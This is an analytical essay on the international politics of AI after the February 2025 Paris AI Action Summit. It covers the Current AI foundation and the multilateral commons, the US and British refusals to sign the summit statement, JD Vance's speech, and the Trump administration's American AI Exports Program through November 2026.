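# The Trump administration's rejection of multilateral AI commons at and after the 2025 Paris summit

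## What the Paris summit offered in February 2025

On 10 and 11 February 2025 France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, with India as co-chair. France and its partners proposed at the meeting that governments, foundations and companies jointly fund AI resources that anyone could use, such as datasets, models and safety tools. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the summit's closing statement. From July 2025 the Trump administration promoted the export of complete American AI systems to other countries as an alternative. The dispute over the two approaches was still continuing in December 2026. Accounts of it often conflate three positions that a government can hold separately: refusing to sign a summit statement, opposing international rules for AI, and opposing shared AI built for public benefit.

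### What an AI commons is, and why it needs money

An AI commons is a pool of datasets, models or tools that anyone may use and that several parties fund and maintain together. It is multilateral when several governments share the cost.

A commons can hold datasets, models and safety tools. English dominates the largest language models, and a developer who wants to serve speakers of a smaller language needs text or speech in that language to train on. One of the first projects to win a grant from the foundation launched in Paris is assembling datasets for more than 50 African languages, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. The models in a commons can be open-weight, meaning that anybody can download and run their weights, the numbers that training produces. The Swiss AI initiative developed one such model, Apertus, with Switzerland's national supercomputing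 centre in a crucial role, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025). The same survey gives Inspect as an example of a safety tool. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, maintains this free software for testing language models.

The economic case for paying jointly starts from Paul Samuelson's 1954 theory of public spending, which *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI. One person's use of a public good leaves no less for anyone else, and keeping people out costs too much to be practical. Street lighting is a textbook case, and an openly licensed dataset comes close, since extra copies cost almost nothing and nobody can easily charge for files that are already free online. Each possible funder therefore does best by waiting for someone else to pay, which economists call free-riding. If everyone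 waits, nobody builds the dataset, even when its total value to users far exceeds its cost. A company can avoid this problem by keeping a model's weights on its own servers and selling access.

Upkeep is a separate problem. Garrido-Merchán argues in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that copying a dataset takes nothing away from it, but the labour needed to curate it, document it, host it and defend its licence is scarce. The argument draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared fisheries and irrigation systems. AI developers' crawlers, which download web pages in bulk, have increased costs for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, enough that *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) raises the question of whether hosts of free content are subsidising the AI industry. Software also needs upkeep. Many people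 run open models on their own machines with a free program called llama.cpp, and *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) warns that models will not stay open in practice if such programs depend on unstable financing and volunteers.

Models bring a further expense, because somebody has to pay for computing every time one produces an answer. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, call large models "impure public goods" for this reason. Their comparison is with a library whose books are free but whose catalogue has grown so vast that readers must hire a guide to find anything. They want public money for running and improving models as well as for training them. (Tan has an affiliation with Current AI, the foundation launched in Paris, so this is an argument from inside the camp.)

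Many open models exist without any intergovernmental fund. Meta has released weights for years, and volunteer groups such as EleutherAI and LAION built models that matched those of closed laboratories when they came out. Tan and colleagues reply that a company can stop releasing weights or tighten the licence whenever it likes, and that the volunteers did some of their most important training on publicly funded supercomputers. That reply is fair, but it doesn't show that public money could keep pace with the most capable models. Discouragingly, they also report that European governments spread their computing grants over so many national-language models that no single project had enough to train a frontier one. This could be read as a reason for governments to pool their money or as a warning about how they spend it.

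An open licence is also not enough by itself. Stinckwich and colleagues interviewed and surveyed specialists in richer and poorer countries. Those in places less prepared for AI put more weight on free access, local languages and training. The researchers conclude that without shared computing and people able to evaluate a model locally, openness can reproduce dependence on foreign suppliers instead of reducing it.

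### From safety to "action"

The Paris meeting was the third in a series that began with a focus on safety at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and continued in Seoul in May 2024. France widened the agenda to five topics, which the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists as public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Mitchell Baker, chair of the Mozilla Foundation, said in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* that open-source AI had been treated as a risk at Bletchley, but that in Paris she saw growing agreement that safety depends on openness.

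### Current AI

The main vehicle for the commons was Current AI, a grant-making foundation that launched on 11 February with $400 million. Kahn's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) described the sum as an endowment, while Current AI's launch release, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), described it as an investment. "Commitments", the word The Next Web later used, is safer. A second version of the release added a target of raising $2.5 billion over five years.

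The founders divided the work into data, openness and accountability. For data, they wanted to widen access to locally relevant datasets in fields such as media, healthcare and education. Martin Tisné, the foundation's founder and France's envoy for public-interest AI, told Kahn that governments often hold valuable data that the public cannot easily access. He said they could also create datasets that private companies cannot, provided they protected people's privacy. Openness meant common standards and free tools, and Tisné also wanted smaller models for particular uses, which use less energy and are easier for developers to check for bias. Accountability covered audits of models and datasets, public engagement, and ways to measure AI's social and environmental effects.

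This plan rests on the view that public-interest AI is held back by a lack of data rather than computing power. Tisné said so, and ten governments agreed in *The Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2025), a short document published on the day of the launch. The view is plausible for the small, specialised models they had in mind. It also suited a foundation with $400 million, which buys very little computing power by the standard of France's own plans. At the same summit, France announced more than €109 billion of investment in AI infrastructure and deployment on its own soil, according to the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025). Tan and colleagues, by contrast, treat the cost of computing as one of the main obstacles.

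Six of the seven core partners listed in the launch release were American companies or philanthropies: Google, Salesforce, the MacArthur Foundation, the Ford Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and AI Collaborative, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. The seventh was the French government. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn, and Fidji Simo, then head of Instacart and a member of OpenAI's board, were among 11 industry figures who signed an open letter in support. Tisné nonetheless pitched the project to countries other than the United States and China, telling Kahn that these countries were "more in the same boat" than they thought.

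The governments behind Current AI were those that endorsed the charter: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. (India is missing from the partner list in the first version of the launch release.) They supported "a global initiative for AI in the public interest" and committed to identifying their contributions by 30 June 2025. The charter does not specify an amount. France contributed €100 million, according to The Next Web, but neither version of the release gives a figure for any other state. Gulf News' *11 tech bosses back launch of 'public interest' AI partnership* did report Current AI's announcement that Germany, Finland, Chile and Nigeria would be among the funders.

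The multilateral part of the commons had little substance at the start. In Paris the ten governments agreed on values and a deadline, but left the rules on contributing for later. Governments can free-ride just as individuals can, since a country that pays nothing can still download the dataset. According to Garrido-Merchán's summary, one of the conditions Ostrom found in lasting commons is that the rules on taking match the rules on contributing.

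A non-profit called ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) had launched at the summit a day before Current AI, with more than $27 million for its first four years. In its announcement, *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025), ROOST promised free, open-source software to detect, review and report child sexual abuse material, along with engineers to help small companies and public bodies install it. The founding partners included OpenAI, Google, Discord, Roblox and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Three of Current AI's core partners, Google, AI Collaborative and the McGovern foundation, were also founding partners of ROOST. In *Launching ROOST*, its president, Camille François, called it a "shared commons" of safety tools. The description fits, but the commons is not multilateral, since no government appears among the founding partners. The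 French government also publicised some smaller shared resources around the summit, including AI Energy Score, which compares the energy performance of more than 200 models, and an open database of satellite data for flood warnings.

### What the Paris statement says

The Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, also dated 11 February, is separate from the charter and has a different, much longer list of supporters. It is a couple of pages long, and Canada, one of about sixty signatories, has the full text on its Prime Minister's website (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025).

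The summit statement contains little on open models. The signatories describe their actions as resting on science, policy standards and solutions, with the solutions "focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks". They do not commit to releasing or funding a model, and the end of the quoted phrase makes the work on open models subject to each country's own law. The statement also lists openness among its priorities, alongside safety, transparency and ethics.

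The passage on public-interest AI is more concrete. It says that "founding members have launched" a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator to support digital public goods and to help with data, model development, audit, computing, talent and financing. This attributes the launch to the founding members, not the signatories. The name Current AI does not appear, but this is evidently the same project, since Partnership on AI's *AI Action Summit*, by a member of the summit's steering committee, describes Current AI as "a global foundation and incubator".

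The signatories stress an urgent need to reduce inequality between countries and help developing countries build their own AI capacity, but they set no amount or date. They also want to avoid "market concentration", which has obvious implications for the largest AI companies, but they propose no measure to prevent it. On sustainability, they note the first discussion of AI and energy at a summit and welcome an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. They also envisage a network of observatories to study how AI changes jobs.

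The statement comes closest to an obligation in its passage on international governance. Participants "reaffirmed their commitment" to start two United Nations bodies, a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel. Both came from the Global Digital Compact, which UN members had already adopted in 2024. The rest of the passage concerns coordinating existing efforts and avoiding duplication. The statement creates no regulator, binding rule or power of inspection. Still, a government that disliked any UN role in AI could find something more definite to object to here than in the lines on open models. The statement covers safety in one short paragraph, which commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and takes note of the voluntary commitments launched there.

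None of this had legal force. When the European Commission asked member states for permission to endorse the text, it told them the summit's statements would take the form of a "non-binding instrument", as the Council of the European Union recorded. Signing also cost nothing, because the statement includes no sum of money and no contribution to any fund.

Italy is the clearest proof that a government could sign the statement without joining the foundation. On 6 February 2025 all EU member states voted to let the Commission endorse the text, but Italy attached a reservation, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). It said it would assess "at a later stage" whether to join the Platform and Incubator, because too few details were available. Italy then signed the statement, but it is not among the ten countries of the charter. Nearly fifty other signatories,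 including Japan, Brazil and China, are also not among the ten.

All ten countries that endorsed the charter also signed the statement, so no country in Paris funded the commons while refusing the statement, although nothing in the charter ruled this out. The two were linked politically, because anyone who signed the statement endorsed its favorable description of the platform. But the British government, which did not sign, maintains Inspect for anyone to use, and Google, Salesforce and the American foundations paid into Current AI even though Washington had not signed.

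## Vance's speech and the American and British refusals

JD Vance, the US vice-president, spoke at the summit for about 15 minutes on 11 February. It was his first speech abroad in that office, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Reporters and academics have since looked to the speech for the American reasons for not signing, because the US government gave no others that day.

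In the full transcript of about 2,360 words, published in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), Vance did not mention Current AI, public-interest AI, open-source or open-weight models, the United Nations or the summit statement. He used "open" and "openness" for three other things: the spirit in which America would work with partners, its light regulation at home, and the "open marketplace of ideas".

### The argument of the speech

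Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He thought conferences on new technology tended to be too risk-averse, when AI called for the opposite. He closed on the same theme, recalling that he had held the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French hero of the American Revolution. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but tools of liberty in the right ones. He also said that safety concerns would not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters". This part of the speech is about how far governments should restrain AI. A fund that pays for datasets in African languages does not restrain AI, and its founders could have made much the same case for opportunity. President Macron had already shifted the summit's focus toward opportunity, and CSIS judged that the Trump administration agreed with the shift.

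Vance then criticized "excessive regulation", which he said "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He accused the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, of making American companies police "so-called misinformation". He also said that complying with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, cost small firms so much that some simply blocked European users. America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies, he said. These objections concerned regulation, not joint funding. He did not reject international rules outright, and asked for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI instead of strangling it.

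Part of this argument could support a commons, although Vance did not draw that conclusion. He warned that dominant companies often ask for safety rules that keep competitors out, and he promised a level playing field for "big tech, little tech and all other developers". He also spoke up for start-ups and graduate students. Free datasets and testing tools are most useful to developers like these, who cannot afford to make their own.

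Vance cited image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women as examples of ideological bias. He blamed "governments, businesses and nonprofit organizations" for advancing social agendas through AI, and he promised that systems developed in America would be free of such bias. He was criticizing the output of AI products and foreign rules on speech. The complaint could extend to a jointly funded dataset, because somebody has to choose what goes into it, and an administration this suspicious of non-profits might well distrust a foundation that also planned to audit models. Vance gave no such example, however, so this is an extrapolation from his speech.

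In the passage on workers, Vance said AI would never replace human beings and would raise wages. He promised that schools would teach students to supervise AI tools and that American workers would have a seat at the table in major policy decisions. These remarks had little to do with regulation and nothing to do with joint funding, and they gave him no reason to refuse the statement. Three Oxford academics, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, pointed out in *The Paris AI Summit* that the signatories made similar commitments on jobs.

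The part of Vance's speech most relevant to a commons was his offer to make America the "partner of choice". He said the United States had every component of "the full AI stack", from chip design to algorithms to applications. The administration would keep the most powerful systems in the United States, on American-designed and American-made chips, but it did not want to "go it alone" and hoped to partner "with all of you" as other countries expanded their use of AI. Under this offer, other countries would gain access to AI by adopting American technology, whereas Current AI's founders wanted them to help pay for resources that nobody would own exclusively. A health ministry could run an American model and also contribute recordings to an open speech dataset in its own language, but the two offers compete for the same governments' money and attention, and Vance presented only the American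 one. The administration turned his offer into an export policy that July.

His last warning was about deals with authoritarian states. Vance named no country, but he described subsidised exports "from CCTV to 5G equipment" and said that buyers were chaining themselves to an "authoritarian master". He added an old Silicon Valley adage: "if you aren't paying for the product, you are the product." Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, a report for the German broadcaster DW, discussed this warning alongside the rise of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had released a free reasoning model a month before the speech, and shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia had dropped 17%.

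Vance was objecting to control by a foreign state that could "dig in and seize your information infrastructure". Funding a dataset that anyone can copy and inspect gives no such control, although the adage, taken literally, would also count against every free dataset in a commons and the model weights that Meta gives away. China had signed the summit statement but was not among the governments behind Current AI, so the warning fits the statement's signatories better than Current AI's funders.

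### Who signed

Counts of the signatories differ mainly because the French presidency changed its list. The first version, in the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has 58 numbered entries for countries but lists Estonia twice, which leaves 57, the figure Tasioulas and colleagues used. It also lists fifteen organisations, including the UN, the OECD, the European Commission, the AI company Hugging Face, and two American non-profits, Partnership on AI and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

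The corrected version removes a duplicate entry for Estonia, adds Cambodia and keeps only two organisations, the European Union and the African Union Commission. With 58 countries, that makes 60 signatories. The copy from the Prime Minister of Canada and the French government's translation, AI Action Summit's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), have the same list.

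The figure of 61 is harder to explain because neither list supports it. Computer Weekly reported 61 countries, and CSIS reported 61 "countries and regional blocs". AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) traced the number to a statement from the Élysée, the French president's office. It may come from the numbering of the first list, where the European Commission is entry 61, but that is a guess.

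The refusals set the United States and Britain apart from most of their closest allies, since all 27 EU members signed, as did Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that several other countries from the Bletchley process also refused. The Paris text still had far more signatories than the Bletchley text, which had 29, or the Seoul text, which had 11, by CSIS's count.

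### The American reasons

Reuters reported that the United States "did not immediately explain" its decision. All more specific explanations from that week came from unnamed officials or from inference. Hallam, for instance, explained the American refusal by quoting Vance on regulation and censorship, although Vance had not connected either to the statement.

The Financial Times's *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI* cites an official from a signatory country who was present for the talks on the text. The official said that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off, and the newspaper pointed to the priority of "reinforcing international cooperation" on governance. The source is one anonymous official from a government on the other side of the argument, but the account is first-hand.

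According to RUSI, The Times reported that Washington had demanded that the summit statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impacts or the United Nations. The final version omits existential risk but includes the other two. LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* cited reports of American concern over words such as "open", "inclusive", "transparent" and "sustainable". Many observers also suspected that the language on diversity contributed to the refusal, which would fit Vance's remarks about social agendas. PYMNTS recounted that a source close to the organisers told reporters they had expected the refusal because of America's resistance to stringent regulation. That explanation is weaker than the others because the statement contains no regulation.

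Several of these accounts may be true at once. The word "open" is the only item in them related to shared AI resources, and the statement's list of priorities uses it as one of seven adjectives for AI in general. None of the reported objections concerned the Public Interest AI Platform or joint funding of AI.

### The British reasons

The British government did give reasons, and it repeated them for months in nearly the same words. A spokesperson told the BBC (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*) that Britain agreed with much of the text but had not signed because it did not provide "enough practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Lord Vallance, a minister, gave the same answer to a parliamentary question two weeks later (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), and Twycross (2025), another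 minister, repeated it in a letter to a member of the House of Lords in July.

Nobody in the British government said publicly which words it objected to. In April Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked which ones Britain had wanted removed, and Vallance offered to write to her with "the precise details", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told the BBC it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. A commentator in Worldcrunch wrote that "no one seems to know why" Britain refused.

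A person close to the British government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", and a government source quoted by PYMNTS mentioned specific language that Britain had been unable to amend. A text can be too vague and too restrictive in different places, but Britain's official complaint implied that it wanted firmer commitments, while the private one implied that it wanted looser ones.

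The security objection makes some sense. The statement left out national security, and a footnote limits it to civil uses of AI. The footnote describes this limit as the approach of earlier summits, though, and Britain had signed their declarations. The Paris summit differed in the attention it gave to dangerous capabilities. Bletchley dealt with AI that could help people mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons, while in Paris, according to a complaint in RUSI's commentary, participants had to hold their presentations on such threats in hotels around the city.

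Many people suspected that Britain was following Washington. Tasioulas and colleagues thought the refusal reflected strategic alignment with the United States and an existing preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. Downing Street denied that the United States was the reason. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* quoted a spokesman as saying "This isn't about the US" and that the declaration did not reflect British positions on "opportunity and security". The suspicion is reasonable given the timing, but none of these accounts offers direct evidence for it. Twycross's letter is some evidence against it, because she wrote that British AI legislation must fit "a broader global approach to AI security". If the Financial Times's witness was right about the Americans, Washington wanted less about international governance in the declaration, while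 London, at least officially, wanted it spelled out. CSIS likewise concluded that the two governments had refused "for very different reasons".

Britain did join other initiatives at the summit. Twycross listed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. Judging by their names, neither seems to have been a fund for shared datasets or models, but they show that Britain was choosing among the summit's initiatives rather than boycotting it.

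### Reactions in February 2025

Supporters in Washington praised the speech for its stance on regulation. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market R Street Institute, called it a rejection of "European-style, risk-averse" rules. The institute argued that Europe had fallen behind because layers of restrictions had discouraged innovation and investment. It warned that if such rules also held back American companies, autocratic governments would fill the gap, and free speech and privacy would suffer along with Western industry. It saw Vance's remarks on partnership as an invitation for Europe to change course. In *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, an opinion piece for the conservative Daily Signal, Hodges (2025) wrote that Vance was telling Europe to stop overregulating, large technology companies to stop using regulation against smaller rivals,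 and China to expect America to block its misuse of AI. Neither piece mentioned the summit statement or Current AI.

The British trade body UKAI cautiously welcomed the government's refusal to sign. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, told the BBC that environmental responsibility had to be balanced against the industry's growing need for energy, and that he wanted to keep opportunities to work with American partners. The energy argument is an awkward reason to welcome the refusal, because the government had just signed a separate agreement on sustainability.

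The critics Computer Weekly quoted also argued mostly about regulation. Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, found the American refusal unsurprising because the administration "blacklists these terms", referring to words like inclusive and equitable. She also thought Vance had contradicted himself by championing new competitors and workers' voices, which she thought needed protection through regulation. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute asked who benefits when opaque software can fire people without an explanation. The fact-checking charity Full Fact warned that Britain was risking its credibility as a leader on trustworthy AI.

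Tasioulas and colleagues accepted Vance's point that incumbents can exploit safety rules. They replied that a government worried about dominant companies should use antitrust law against them, and doubted that the Trump administration would do so. On free speech, they argued that an "America First" policy must allow other nations to put their own values first. They also credited Vance with raising a real difficulty about energy, since AI needs a great deal of it now even if it later helps to produce cleaner power.

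Some of the harshest critics of the statement wanted stronger international action. According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told Computer Weekly that the statement contained no tools for holding technology companies accountable. By itself, then, a refusal to sign is poor evidence of hostility to global governance of AI.

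### Whether the refusals rejected the commons

According to the summit statement, only the founding members launched the public-interest AI platform. A footnote in the AI Action Summit's first version of the text identifies them as nine governments, the ten behind the charter except Switzerland. CSIS summarised the statement as an agreement by all its signatories to launch the platform, which makes the refusals to sign look like a rejection of shared AI. But the signatories outside the founding group are not credited with the launch either, and nobody accuses them of rejecting the commons.

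In Computer Weekly's report, Mike Bracken, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, said that the refusals should not overshadow Current AI and the summit's other practical results, which he called "far more important than the communique". Marcus was critical of the statement but saw promise in the foundation if it found enough support and stayed independent. She wanted governments to invest in alternatives so that the public "avoids paying extortionate rent to a few large companies for a generation".

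None of the February accounts reports an American objection to joint funding, a declined invitation to contribute, or pressure on Google and Salesforce to withdraw from Current AI, any of which would be better evidence of a rejection than what the accounts do contain. If multilateral language was enough to put the Americans off a non-binding text, they would probably have been even less willing to pay into a fund run with other governments. Vance also told an audience being courted for a commons that America already had everything they needed. Together these points suggest that Washington had little interest in the project and had a rival offer in mind, but they do not show that it opposed the project.

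The claim is weaker still for Britain. Its stated complaints concerned governance and security, and its anonymous sources never mentioned the platform.

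## The American alternative: exporting complete AI systems, July 2025 to November 2026

The Trump administration turned Vance's offer of partnership into policy on 23 July 2025, when it published its AI strategy, *Winning the Race* (usually called the AI Action Plan), and President Trump signed Executive Order 14320. The order created the American AI Exports Program, a Commerce Department scheme to promote complete American AI systems abroad. By November 2026 Commerce was calling it the American SI (for "Super Intelligence") Exports Program.

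### The AI Action Plan

The Plan argued that other countries wanted AI and would turn to America's rivals if American companies didn't supply it, an outcome it called an "unforced error". It recommended selling the whole stack, from hardware and models to applications and standards, to any country willing to join "America's AI alliance". The Commerce Department would collect proposals from groups of companies, and the government's trade and development-finance agencies would help the chosen groups close deals.

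The Plan is much less enthusiastic about international bodies. It lists the United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and the G20 among those that have proposed AI frameworks, and objects that too many of these efforts favour burdensome regulation, or vague codes of conduct that promote cultural agendas at odds with American values. It also objects that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The Plan thus put in writing much of what unnamed officials and observers had given five months earlier as the American reasons for refusing the Paris statement. But it does not recommend leaving any of these bodies. It supports cooperation among like-minded countries and asks American diplomats to argue for lighter rules within them. The Plan opposes one kind of global governance, but none of its objections concerns countries sharing the cost of a dataset.

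The Plan's position on open-weight models closely resembles that of Current AI's supporters. Start-ups can build on such models without depending on a single supplier, businesses and governments can run them on data too sensitive to send to an outside company, and academics need the weights to do rigorous experiments. The Plan leaves the decision to release a model to its developer, but it asks the federal government to create a supportive environment. It also backs the National AI Research Resource, a pilot scheme that gives researchers computing, data and models they could not otherwise afford. Its purpose differs from that of the Paris efforts, however, because it values open models partly for their "geostrategic value" as potential global standards and wants the leading ones to be American.

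In August 2025 the National Science Foundation, a federal research funder, committed $75 million to a project at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, to build fully open models for science. Nvidia contributed another $77 million. France had contributed €100 million to Current AI, so the American government was spending a broadly similar sum on open AI without any multilateral body. A researcher in Nairobi can download what Ai2 releases as freely as anything Current AI funds. However, her government has no say in which languages and training data Ai2 chooses, and no other country has promised to keep the project going if the American government withdraws. The arrangement avoids the free-rider problem because one funder expects enough benefit to pay without waiting for the others.

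### What goes into a package

In October 2025, Commerce published a request in the Federal Register for public comment on how the export scheme should work, and received 238 comments. The following April, its export-promotion arm, the International Trade Administration, issued the rules in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). The agency asked companies to form "pre-set" consortia, standing teams that can offer foreign buyers a full-stack package at any time.

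A package has five layers. A health ministry that wanted help reading chest X-rays, for example, would need computers to run the system, tools to clean and label its scans, a model, protection against intruders, and software that radiologists could use. A consortium has to offer something in every layer, although a buyer may take only some of them. The rules on nationality differ by layer.

| Layer | What it includes | Main nationality rule |
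|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardware | Chips, servers, storage, cloud services, networking | At least 51% US content by value normally satisfies the content test |
| 2. Data | Pipelines and labelling systems | No supplier from a country of concern |
| 3. Models | AI models and systems | US owners hold at least 51% of the company that owns the model, with an exception for open-weight models |
| 4. Security | Protection for models and systems | No supplier from a country of concern |
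| 5. Applications | Software for uses such as health, farming or finance | No supplier from a country of concern |

No member, subcontractor or local partner in a consortium may come from a "country of concern", a category in American defence law that includes China. Under the hardware rule, US content means value from manufacturing in the United States. The 51% threshold is demanding because factories in Taiwan make so many advanced chips, but Commerce can approve a package that falls short of it.

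A consortium can take any legal form and has no minimum number of members, but it must include the largest supplier in each layer. One member, the anchor, submits the proposal and deals with the government. The anchor must be an American company with its main place of business in the United States, no foreign parent and some experience selling abroad.

Under the exception for open-weight models, a foreign organisation may own the model if an American-owned company deploys, adapts, secures and supports it. On a plain reading, an American firm could include Apertus, the open model from Switzerland's public research institutions, in a package and sell it to Kenya with Washington's endorsement. Commerce will not accept open-weight models from developers in countries of concern, which rules out DeepSeek's. The exception matters for the argument over the commons because it means the programme does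 not exclude a model for being free or for being funded by a foreign public body.

In February 2026, the administration gave foreign companies a somewhat larger role by announcing a National Champions Initiative for leading AI firms in partner countries. Under the April rules, such a firm can be the main hardware supplier or provide the models in a package for its own country, but only in exceptional cases. A French champion could fill one of these roles in an American consortium's bid for France, but not in a bid for Morocco. The February announcements also included development finance and a Tech Corps, which would send technically skilled volunteers abroad through the Peace Corps to help countries use American AI.

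### From applications to 33 consortia

Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) reported in March that delays and some confusion had marred the programme's rollout. Companies could apply from 1 April to 30 June 2026, and they submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

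Each applicant had to name at least one target country or region and describe the foreign competition there. It did not have to name a buyer, but it could include letters of interest from buyers. The Commerce secretary consulted the departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office, then judged whether the package served the national interest. The criteria covered compliance with the rules, the aims of the executive order, national security and cybersecurity. Commerce used no fixed scoring formula. It did not limit how many proposals it could designate, and it promised to designate every one that it found to be in the national interest.

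Commerce had planned to check each proposal within 14 business days and decide within another 60 days, so complete applications would have had answers by about 20 September. It named the first 33 consortia on 16 November. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) noted that only 19 companies lead them, because several lead more than one. The 19 include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. The other 45 applications have not necessarily failed, since this was a first group.

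Commerce also announced an "on-demand" route, open from 30 November, for companies that have already identified a particular foreign deal. These applicants need to cover only the layers the deal requires. That could suit buyers better, because a government that already has data centres may want only a model and someone to install it.

### What designation is worth

The most certain benefit is publicity. Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’* that American commercial diplomats will offer the designated packages to foreign governments and companies from a "menu". Commerce may also introduce a consortium to foreign officials, speed up the review of its export licences and refer it to federal lenders. The faster review could help a seller whose customer is waiting for chips that need an export licence.

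The call for proposals sets aside no new money for the packages. It offers only "priority routing" for referrals, and each lending agency still applies its own standards. This is weaker than the "priority access" to federal financing that Commerce said in the Federal Register designated packages would get, a phrase repeated on the programme's website, the Commerce Department's *AI Consortia*. The financing tools named in the executive order, as Commerce summarised them in the Federal Register, include government loans and guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance and help with feasibility studies.

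Under the same call, designation does not guarantee a licence, a loan, diplomatic support on any particular deal or a customer. Commerce may also still help American companies outside the programme, including a designated consortium's competitors.

### Salesforce's package

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, leads one of the 33 consortia. It must have applied between April and June, since no other route was open then. Kendall Collins, who runs the company's government cloud business, Missionforce, leads the bid. According to Stan, the package runs on Hyperforce, Salesforce's cloud system, using infrastructure in the United States. Informatica manages the data. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, run through a platform called Agentforce, using Salesforce's xGen models and other companies' models.

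Every product named there belongs to Salesforce, including Informatica, which it bought in 2025. On this description, the package looks like an existing product range with a government endorsement rather than a new alliance of American suppliers. A foreign ministry can now hear about it from American diplomats as well as Salesforce's sales staff. The rest is ordinary procurement, in which the ministry negotiates a price, chooses the parts it wants and signs a contract with Salesforce, not the US government.

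Salesforce was already selling to foreign governments before the designation, so it is hard to argue that it needed an introduction to them. The company says its technology supports government work in more than 30 countries. A month before the designation, it announced an agreement with the British tax authority worth up to £2 billion over as many as 15 years (Daly, 2026, *Salesforce Selected by HMRC to Modernise Tax Services for UK Citizens*). That contract is mainly for customer-records software with AI assistance, so it is weak evidence of demand for full-stack packages.

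Salesforce was also a core partner when Current AI launched. The two commitments are compatible, because a dataset that Current AI pays for could improve a model that Salesforce later sells.

### Chip licences and Pax Silica

Some of the largest American AI exports come through direct agreements between governments. On 23 November 2026, a week after the designations, the Commerce Department (2026) announced a deal with Qatar to authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028. Qatar's national AI company can receive up to 100,000 of them, and American companies can install up to 200,000 in data centres they run there. Commerce valued the chips at tens of billions of dollars. In the announcement, it traced the deal to an economic agreement that Trump made with Qatar in May 2025, two months before the executive order, and did not mention the exports programme.

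Commerce was tightening its controls in the same month. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. A Brazilian firm that wants to own its chips therefore faces a licensing requirement that an American cloud company building in Brazil can avoid. The rule has a security purpose, but it also makes the American-run option easier to buy and faster licence review more valuable to a consortium whose customer wants its own chips.

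The administration has also built a coalition of partner countries, Pax Silica, to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips. The State Department launched it in December 2025. Combs (2026) reports in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* that at an event in Washington in June 2026, the United States announced new initiatives to expand it. The administration is therefore willing to work on AI with several governments at once. But Pax Silica is limited to trusted suppliers, and countries outside it gain no dataset or model they can download.

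### Would the sales have happened anyway?

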